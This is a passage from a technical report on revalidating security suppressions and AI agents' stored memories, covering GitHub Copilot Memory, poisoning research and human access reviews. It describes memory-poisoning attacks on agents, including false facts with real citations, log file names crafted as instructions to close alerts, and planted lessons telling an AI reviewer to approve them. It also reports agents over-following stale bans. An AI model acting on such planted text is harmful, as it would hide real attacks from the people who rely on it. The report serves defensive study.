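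GitHub explains the design with the example of a version number that appears in three of a project's files, one each for the client, the server and the documentation. When Copilot reviews a change that updates all three, it stores the fact that the numbers must match, the reason, and three citations, each giving a file and line number.

At the start of a later session, the system adds the project's most recent memories to the agent's instructions. Before applying a memory, the agent reads the cited lines of code. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the code still supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent should renew it.

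GitHub's agents compare each stored fact with the current code when they read it. GitHub considered a background service to remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and retire old facts, but decided that it would be complicated and expensive, and that agents would still have to check facts when they read them. Looking up a few lines of code takes little work, and GitHub measured no significant delay. The check also deals with facts learned from changes that developers later abandoned.

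GitHub's engineers describe the check as an instruction to the agent. GitHub's documentation states more firmly that Copilot uses only validated facts, but it doesn't describe a separate program that enforces this. Whether there is one could matter, because in Shen and colleagues' tests a warning in the prompt worked far less well than a filter outside the model.

Copilot also remembers users' preferences, such as how they like summaries written. It may cite the user's own words as evidence for a preference, and it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. This is a much weaker test than comparing a fact with code. The check on a triage lesson about an authorised supplier would be similarly weak unless the agent could consult something like a register of current contracts.

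### From automatic expiry to renewal

GitHub said that memories expired after 28 days when it announced the public preview of Copilot Memory in January 2026, and again in March in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). According to the current documentation, Copilot deletes a fact or preference after 28 days without use, and the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry.

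The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because agents in the original design already had instructions to store a useful, verified fact again to refresh its date. According to the newer documentation for Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an agent can now upvote a verified memory instead of storing a duplicate, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement.

The result is a use-renewed TTL in which a use counts only if the fact passes its check. If every such use resets the timer and uses come at random, a fact that Copilot uses once a week on average lasts about a year. One that it uses every three days on average lasts more than 90 years, so in practice it lasts until the code changes. Renewals stop as soon as the code contradicts a stale fact, but a false fact with convincing citations can keep passing the check and being renewed.

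If a user asks the agent to forget a memory, the agent only downvotes it. Permanently deleting it has to be done in the settings on GitHub. Since May 2026, a project's administrators have been able to switch memory off for the whole project. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), this stops Copilot from storing or reading the project's facts but doesn't delete existing ones. A planted fact could therefore still be there when somebody switches memory back on, unless the 28-day timer has removed it.

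### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub's engineers tested the check by planting memories that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant lines or to places that didn't exist. In every case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the memory. GitHub didn't publish the number of cases.

These kinds of false memory were the easiest to catch, because a glance at the cited lines was enough. A more careful attacker would cite real and relevant code. Suppose a planted memory says that the gateway (the program that receives all requests) checks every user's permissions, so new pages don't need their own check. It cites a real permission check in the gateway, but that check covers only some pages. An agent that reads only the cited line would find support for the memory, validate it and restart the timer.

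Copilot stores facts about a project only in response to actions by people with write access to it, which prevents direct attacks by strangers. But a maintainer might ask Copilot to review a stranger's code, and Copilot could then store a false fact from it. GitHub's results don't cover such an attack.

GitHub also ran A/B tests, in which some developers' agents had memory and others' did not.

| Measure | With memory | Without memory |
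|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's proposed changes that developers merged | 90% | 83% |
| Positive feedback on code review comments | 77% | 75% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.00001). They show that the feature as a whole is useful to developers, but not how much the checking contributes, because GitHub didn't compare checked memories with unchecked ones. Developers can also merge changes that contain mistakes.

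A separate trial on past code reviews is slightly more informative about stale facts. GitHub deliberately included an unusually large share of memories from abandoned work, and memory still raised precision (the share of Copilot's comments that were right) by 3 per cent and recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4 per cent.

### Agents may not check the memory that matters

Copilot can check every memory before using it because reading three lines of code takes so little work. A triage agent might have to search weeks of logs or ask another team, in which case it has to choose which entries to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, found that agents often choose the wrong ones.

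The agents inherited six one-line memories about a struggling business and could look up the source records for two of them. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, but an agent would see that record only by looking up that memory. The agents then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

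In Nakayashiki's experiments, agents could use a corrected record but seldom looked for one. Six models in the main experiment looked up the ban about one time in five. When the ban was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 trials. After Nakayashiki used one of the two look-ups to show them the right record, the number of decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten other models, the number rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

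Showing the date of the newest record beside each memory made no clear difference. A one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an available action worked much better. In a version with three such memories, it raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The stale memory concerned the action that tempted the agents, so the instruction might work less well elsewhere. When agents had four look-ups for six memories, they checked the ban 89 per cent of the time without any help.

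In Nakayashiki, stale memory made agents too cautious, while a stale triage lesson would make them too relaxed, so the figures don't apply directly to triage. They are still a good reason not to let the agent choose its own checks. Software could instead require a check on any lesson the agent is about to rely on to close an alert. Most alerts probably involve only a few lessons, so the work would be manageable.

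### Evidence that attackers can write

Copilot checks its stored facts against code that only people with write access can change. A security tool usually has to rely on telemetry, the records that machines and cloud services produce about their own activity, and attackers write some of those records.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that a cloud provider records some text exactly as the user's program sends it, including the names of stored files and the label a program uses to identify itself. An intruder can give a hostile program the same label as the backup program, and it would pass a check on that label. An intruder could also name a file so that it reads like an instruction to close the alert, in the hope that a language model reading the log will obey.

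The proposed remedy is to separate what the provider generates, such as the identity and network address behind a request, from what the user's program supplies. The system should limit and clearly mark the program's text before a model reads it, and should never use the raw text to link events. The prototype groups events using only provider-generated fields, but it doesn't yet implement the other protections.

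*PECR* (2026), a design for ranking vulnerabilities in company networks, notes that authentication proves who sent a record but not that the record is true. An intruder who controls an authorised source can send plausible false data. A source can also send so many contradictions that analysts run out of time to examine them, so *PECR* recommends limiting how much work any single source can create. An attacker could similarly overload revalidation by making checks fail repeatedly until a tired team switched them off.

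Evidence from a second source helps if the attacker doesn't control that source too. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of controlling each source. If two sources are independent, the chance of controlling both is 4 per cent. If both are logs on the same server, the chance is still about 20 per cent, because someone with an administrator account on that server can change both logs.

*HunterAgent* (2026), a system that reconstructs attacks after intruders have tampered with the evidence, depends on this kind of independence. It assumes that at least one separate source survives and isn't also under the attacker's control. Such sources might be Windows event logs, network traffic records, and observations from the layer of software beneath the operating system. Only one of its test datasets contains all three in parallel, and the researchers had to build it themselves. An ordinary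 company may not have all three.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that an agent can take a consequential action based on an untrusted memory only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the key detail or the user approves that exact action. A company register and a bank's confirmation count as two sources, but two copies of the same web page don't. In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised where a memory came from succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against existing defences and never against this one.

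Louck's guarantee depends on the system labelling every source correctly, and it doesn't cover memories that only influence an answer. If a triage agent closes alerts itself, the rule could apply to that action, but it wouldn't stop a planted memory from affecting the agent's advice to an analyst.

### Trust that depends on the source

A memory system can also limit how much any one source can change what the agent believes. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, gives each new statement a trust score between 0 and 1:

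trust = the lower of (trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

An entry's score can't exceed the limit for its source, however confident the wording. Without that limit, an attacker could raise the score by writing confidently. When Singh's software judged statements by wording alone, it gave false ones such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB" an average score of 0.96.

The trust score determines how far a statement shifts the agent's belief. If there are only two possible values, a statement with trust score r multiplies the odds in favour of its value by r/(1 − r). At a score of 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the statement has no effect. At 0.2 it is 0.25, so an attacker who repeats the statement 50 times makes the agent less inclined to believe it with each repetition.

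Singh simulated attacks on a belief supported by four trusted statements. The attacker's source had a trust limit of 0.2, and the table shows how often the attacker changed the belief.

| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The most frequent statement wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust depends on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
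| Trust capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence works for sources with a trust limit of 0.5 or less and fails above about 0.55, as expected from the formula. If four trusted statements each score 0.9, their combined odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each statement from an attacker with a trust of 0.6 multiplies the odds against the belief by 1.5, so 22 statements overturn it.

The cap also blocks true corrections from sources with low limits. When Singh sent correct information through a source with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 54 per cent on average, and to 21 per cent in the scenarios with the most conflicting statements. A triage agent that gave employees' emails a low limit could likewise disregard an email correctly reporting that the firm had changed its backup supplier.

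An attacker can also get around the cap by sending false information through a trusted tool. If the system gives the tool's output the tool's own trust level, the attack again succeeds every time. It fails only if the information's low trust limit follows it through every tool and summary. Singh simulated this tracking but did not build it, and assigned the trust limits by hand.

Summaries often fail to preserve the source of their information. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads about a procedure on an outside web page and stores it as the user's own way of working. In tests with several language models on one set of tasks, the summaries misrepresented outside material in this way at least 96 per cent of the time. A later check of the memory's text would find nothing suspicious.

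Xu and colleagues keep the sources of each claim in a separate record that the language model can't edit. Each claim gets the trust level of its least trusted source, and high-risk actions such as payments need a recorded confirmation from the user. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through as long as the records were correct. If a lesson in such a system combined an analyst's correction with text from a suspicious email, any claim that relied on both would get only the email's trust level.

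### Replaying what a suppression hid

A team can test a suppression by replaying old logs, such as those from the last 30 days. It runs the detection rule once with the suppression and once without. The alerts that appear only in the second run are the ones the suppression hid. Hu and colleagues did something similar with source code, using Pylint to list the warnings that each suppression comment hid.

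If the replay finds no hidden alerts, the suppression may be stale, or it may cover a job that runs only once a year. If the hidden alerts all come from the backup program, the reason for the suppression still holds. If some come from another program, the suppression is too broad or somebody is exploiting it. The Sigma suppression for everything under C:\Program Files could easily hide alerts from other programs.

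Reading a random sample of the hidden alerts isn't a reliable way to find an attack. If 3 of 3,000 hidden alerts are malicious and an analyst reads 50, the chance of seeing at least one malicious alert is about 5 per cent. Grouping the alerts by the program's signature, the server and the destination of the data works better. It might show that 2,997 came from the backup program and three from something else. It still wouldn't reveal an attacker who used the genuine backup program and sent data through the usual server.

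A replay can't find activity that was never logged or that an intruder has erased from the logs. It also doesn't work for antivirus exclusions, which leave no results to compare. For these, the team has to scan the folder with the exclusion off, or remove the exclusion and watch the machine, as Microsoft did with Exchange.

For a triage lesson, the team can give the agent the same past alerts with and without the lesson and compare the verdicts. One run of each may not be enough, because language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed verdict could be chance. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested the same unprotected agent on the same conversations three times with the model's randomness set to zero, and the agent's accuracy on a conversation still varied by up to 3 percentage points.

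### What memory defences cost in ordinary use

Most of what an agent reads isn't hostile, so a defence mostly handles harmless material. Bhowmik measured the downsides of four defences when nobody is attacking. The tests used five long conversations and 255 questions about them, with three runs of each set-up.

Three of the defences screened each message before the agent stored anything from it. One looked for suspicious phrases, one blocked messages that didn't come from the user, and one used a language model to check whether the message looked suspicious. The fourth used a language model to assess each memory when the agent retrieved it.

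| Defence | What it blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Nothing | +0.7 | 0% |
| Source check | Nothing | +0.8 | 0% |
| Model screens messages | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Model judges retrieved memories | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and they largely determine its running cost. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any of the defences, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gain of 4.7 points isn't evidence of a benefit, because blocking one message changed which memories the agent formed afterwards. The source check couldn't block anything, because the conversations didn't record where messages came from and the software treated every message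 as the user's. The absence of a loss from this check therefore doesn't contradict the large loss Singh found when true corrections came from sources with low limits.

An earlier version of the study reported that judging retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later traced about two-thirds of that drop to the mistake of comparing defended and undefended agents that used different language models.

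Accuracy doesn't measure everything lost when a defence drops memories. The defence that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of the questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories, and the content of only two gave any reason to drop them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. A triage agent could similarly lose relevant lessons even if few of its verdicts changed.

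None of the four defences compared a memory with current evidence, so these figures don't measure the downsides of revalidation. But a check seems to need the evidence behind a memory, because the defence that dropped so many harmless memories was given only a short extract, without the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens, but has not tested whether this would reduce the mistakes.

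## Does periodic review by people remove what should go?

Periodic review removes some stale entries, but reviewers miss others and leave some undecided. The best measurements come from access reviews, in which managers and system owners confirm which permissions staff still need. In one company's quarterly access review, reviewers removed 1.2 per cent of the permissions and left 4.8 per cent undecided. Because these studies cover permissions, they only suggest how well people would review security exclusions or agent memories. The tasks are similar, though, because in each a reviewer has to judge from a short line on a screen whether an old decision is still justified.

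### The recertification cycle and its default

A recertification cycle has five steps:

1. The security team lists every entry in force, including those on individual machines.
2. It finds an owner for each entry.
3. It shows the owner evidence, such as who added the entry and when a tool last used it.
4. The owner decides to keep, narrow or remove the entry.
5. If the owner doesn't answer by the deadline, the team applies a default, which is either to keep the entry or to remove it.

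A decision to remove an entry still has to be carried out. In the compliance software described in Hyperproof's *Conducting an access review*, a reviewer marks the access that needs changing. A system administrator then has to change it in the application and confirm the change in Hyperproof.

If each review has a chance q of removing a stale entry, the entry outlasts its reason by

average stay = interval × (1/q − 1/2)

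On average, the first review comes half an interval after the reason for an entry ends, and each review that fails to remove the entry adds a full interval. With six-monthly reviews, a stale entry stays for an average of about five months if each review has a 75 per cent chance of removing it, and 21 months if the chance is 25 per cent.

When nobody answers, the default determines q. It is zero if the default is to keep the entry, which then stays indefinitely however often the team reviews it, and one if the default is to remove the entry at the next review. The default therefore matters more than the review interval for entries without an owner. In FireMon's 2026 figures, 45 per cent of firewall rules were without an owner or documentation.

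Removing by default also removes needed entries whose owners are ill or on holiday, so it suits suppressions and lessons better than firewall rules.

### What PCI DSS and NIST require

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review the configurations of firewalls and similar network controls at least once every six months, to confirm that they are still relevant and effective.

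The requirement covers only review, but under the accompanying test, an assessor must also check that the company has removed or updated any configuration it identified as lacking a business justification.

However, the test depends on somebody identifying the stale rule first. The standard's guidance says staff should escalate uncertain cases, but it sets no default for a rule that nobody takes responsibility for. Such a rule could still fail a separate requirement that every allowed service, protocol and port have an approved business reason.

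Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has also required companies to review user accounts every six months. The company must "address" inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. For accounts that programs use, the company sets the interval through its own risk analysis. A review of a triage agent's account would cover the agent's permissions but not its memories.

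NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a similar clause, AC-2(j), which requires only a review. tenfold's *User Access Review* cites the clause as the source of a duty to review user accounts regularly.

### Do reviewers approve everything?

Vendors often say that reviewers approve access without properly checking it. Oleria's *Access reviews are broken, but they don’t have to stay that way*, for example, states that most reviews end in "rubber-stamped approvals". Groll (2025) provides figures from a large European company, which Kern (2026) identifies as a telecommunications provider. In one quarterly review, 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions.

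| Outcome | Permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

About four times as many permissions were left to a default as reviewers removed.

Groll points out that most permissions are correct, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. Earlier quarterly reviews may also have removed many of the bad ones. But some approvals were clearly wrong. Groll used each reviewer's decisions to build a model of how that person decides, then had the other reviewers' models vote on each decision. Models based on more decisions about similar employees and permissions had more weight. If less than 60 per cent of the weighted vote supported keeping a permission, the software flagged the decision.

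The software flagged 33 of 34,744 decisions to keep permissions in one application, and experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, a system administrator had approved four permissions for two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew they had left and had marked their other permissions for removal. The 30 mistakes are a minimum, because Groll chose strict settings to keep the list short.

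An experiment gives a better idea of error rates because the researchers knew the right answers. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked 102 students to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and the students had a one-page description of what each team did. They took 22 minutes on average, about eight seconds per permission.

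Going by the published averages, a typical student correctly removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions but wrongly kept the other 19, almost a quarter. The typical student also wrongly removed about 9 of the 80 needed permissions. All but three students left the permissions in a better state than before.

Reviewers at work probably miss more than the students did. They have less information, excessive permissions are rarer, and a colleague may complain about a removal. Ten specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that 22.8 per cent of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. If that were true of the telecommunications company, and its reviewers were as accurate as the students, the reviewers would have removed about 26 per cent of the permissions, 17 per cent rightly and 9 per cent by mistake. Either the company had far fewer excessive permissions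 than the specialists would expect, or its reviewers missed most of them, but we can't tell which from these figures.

### Better screens and preselected answers

Redesigning the review screen seems to improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, designed a review screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another.

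Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change by preselecting the same answer for every permission. Participants could change any answer before submitting the review, so this differs from a default that applies when nobody completes the review. The error counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions kept (of 80) | Needed permissions removed (of 80) |
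|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | About 20 | About 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | About 21 | About 7 |
| Remove | 21 minutes | About 16 | About 13 |

Preselecting "remove" led to more removals, both right and wrong. The groups differed significantly in the number of removals but not in overall accuracy. Preselection could still be worthwhile for a list of lessons, where wrong removals do little harm.

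Very fast reviews can do more harm than good. The six participants who finished in six minutes or less left the permissions less accurate on average than they were at the start. Forcing people to slow down doesn't guarantee care. One specialist's company required a written note for each permission, and a reviewer got past the check by typing question marks.

### Finding 500 hours

Reviewing 5,000 entries twice a year at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour days. At the students' pace, the same work would take about 23 hours, but the students didn't have to look anything up or ask anyone. Three minutes is enough to read the evidence for a simple entry, but probably not to find out why an old one was added.

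Reviewing a random sample takes less work but leaves most stale entries in place. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 entries are stale. Checking 500 random entries at each review takes 50 hours a year and, if the reviewers judge correctly, estimates the stale share to within about 3.5 percentage points. But the first sample would contain only about 100 stale entries, so about 900 would remain. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a full clean-up is worthwhile.

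Reviewers can remove more of the danger in the same hours by checking the riskiest entries first. A team could start with exclusions for whole drives, suppressions that any program can match by using the right file name, and allow rules that lead to important servers. Software can also rank entries by how unusual they are. At a pharmaceutical technology company, Kern used records of past changes to find which roles people usually gained or lost when they changed jobs. The software found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted 20 strong patterns. The company's experts examined some and found likely cases of excessive access, but didn't establish how many of the 1,157 were wrong.

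A team that reviews entries in ranked order may never reach those near the bottom. It can reserve some review time for a random sample of them, which would also show whether the ranking places dangerous entries too low.

Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to permissions that are new or have changed. This would miss many stale security entries, because an exclusion stays the same when somebody uninstalls the program it was for. The team would also have to check for changes in the program, the machine and the owner.

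Grouping related entries is more promising. By checking whether the company still uses a backup program, a reviewer could decide whether to keep all of the program's exclusions, suppressions, firewall rules and lessons. If the 5,000 entries form 500 groups and each group takes ten minutes, two reviews a year take about 167 hours. However, a wrong answer would affect the whole group.

### Disabling an entry before deleting it

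An administrator who isn't sure about an entry can disable it for a trial period and keep its text. If something breaks, they can restore it in minutes instead of working out what the old rule said. Microsoft's advice on the Exchange exclusions was similar.

The length of the trial matters for rarely used entries. In the earlier firewall example, about 15 of the 415 candidates for deletion were each needed on only one day a year. If those dates stay the same each year, a further 90-day trial would expose about five of the 15. The other ten would fail after the administrator had deleted them. With a one-year trial, all 15 would fail while they were still easy to restore, so the failures would still happen but would be shorter.

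This method works only if somebody notices that the entry is missing. Nobody complains when a block rule stops working, so disabling one could open the network to an attacker. The method suits suppressions and lessons well, because the alerts return and an analyst can examine them. Disabling an antivirus exclusion lets the antivirus scan the folder again. If an alarm follows, the administrator should find out what caused it before restoring the exclusion, because malware behind a planted exclusion would also set off an alarm.

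### What a reviewer of lessons would need to see

Jaferian and colleagues concluded that an access reviewer has to understand the user, their job, the access rights and the history of the policy. Okta's *Access Certification Helping Reviewers Decide whether to Approve or Revoke Access* describes a screen that shows when the company assigned an application to the user, when somebody last reviewed that access, and what earlier reviewers decided. For some applications, the screen also shows the date of last use.

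By analogy, a reviewer of a lesson about Contoso.com would need:

- the original alert, the analyst's correction and the analyst's name
- a current source for the claim, such as the register of supplier contracts
- the date the agent last used the lesson and the number of alerts it helped to close
- examples of those alerts, including the least typical ones
- earlier review decisions, with a clear mark on any that came from a default

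Without that last mark, five renewals that nobody looked at would look the same as five careful approvals. Microsoft's feedback page includes the first item but not the usage figures.

Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. The analyst who taught the lesson knows why, but may have been deceived by an attacker. For network access, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends approval by someone independent of those who manage the configuration. But an independent reviewer may lack the knowledge needed, like the administrator who didn't know that two employees had left. For the Contoso lesson, the person who manages the supplier contract could confirm the fact, and a second analyst could check the closed alerts.

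### Could an AI reviewer help?

Some products already give reviewers automated advice. Oracle's *Perform Access Review* describes recommendations based on how a person's access compares with their colleagues' and on recent changes to the person's profile. Software could similarly flag lessons that no other team needs or whose author has changed jobs.

The first version of Groll's software voted to keep almost every permission, partly because reviewers had approved nearly all the permissions it learned from. Once Groll gave more weight to models with relevant experience, the software found mistakes that the human reviewers had made. An AI reviewer trained on a team's past approvals could start with the same bias toward approval.

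Advice also affects people's decisions. Baumer and colleagues regrouped their results by whether the preselected answer was right. Their averages imply about 23 mistakes in 160 decisions when the right answer was preselected, 34 when the wrong one was, and 28 when none was. Participants often overruled a wrong answer, but the screen suggested the same thing every time, so they had little reason to trust it. People might more readily follow an AI reviewer that was usually right, even when it was wrong.

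An AI reviewer would probably share the triage agent's errors if it read the same memory, as the second agent usually did in Shen and colleagues' tests. It should work from the original alerts and from records that the triage agent can't write, such as the contract register. It would also need protection from planted lessons, which could contain instructions for any reviewer to approve them.

A team can limit the damage from a bad AI reviewer by letting it suspend lessons but not renew them. If it wrongly suspends a lesson, analysts see some false alarms again and can restore it, whereas a wrongly renewed lesson may lead the triage agent to go on closing alerts about a real attack.
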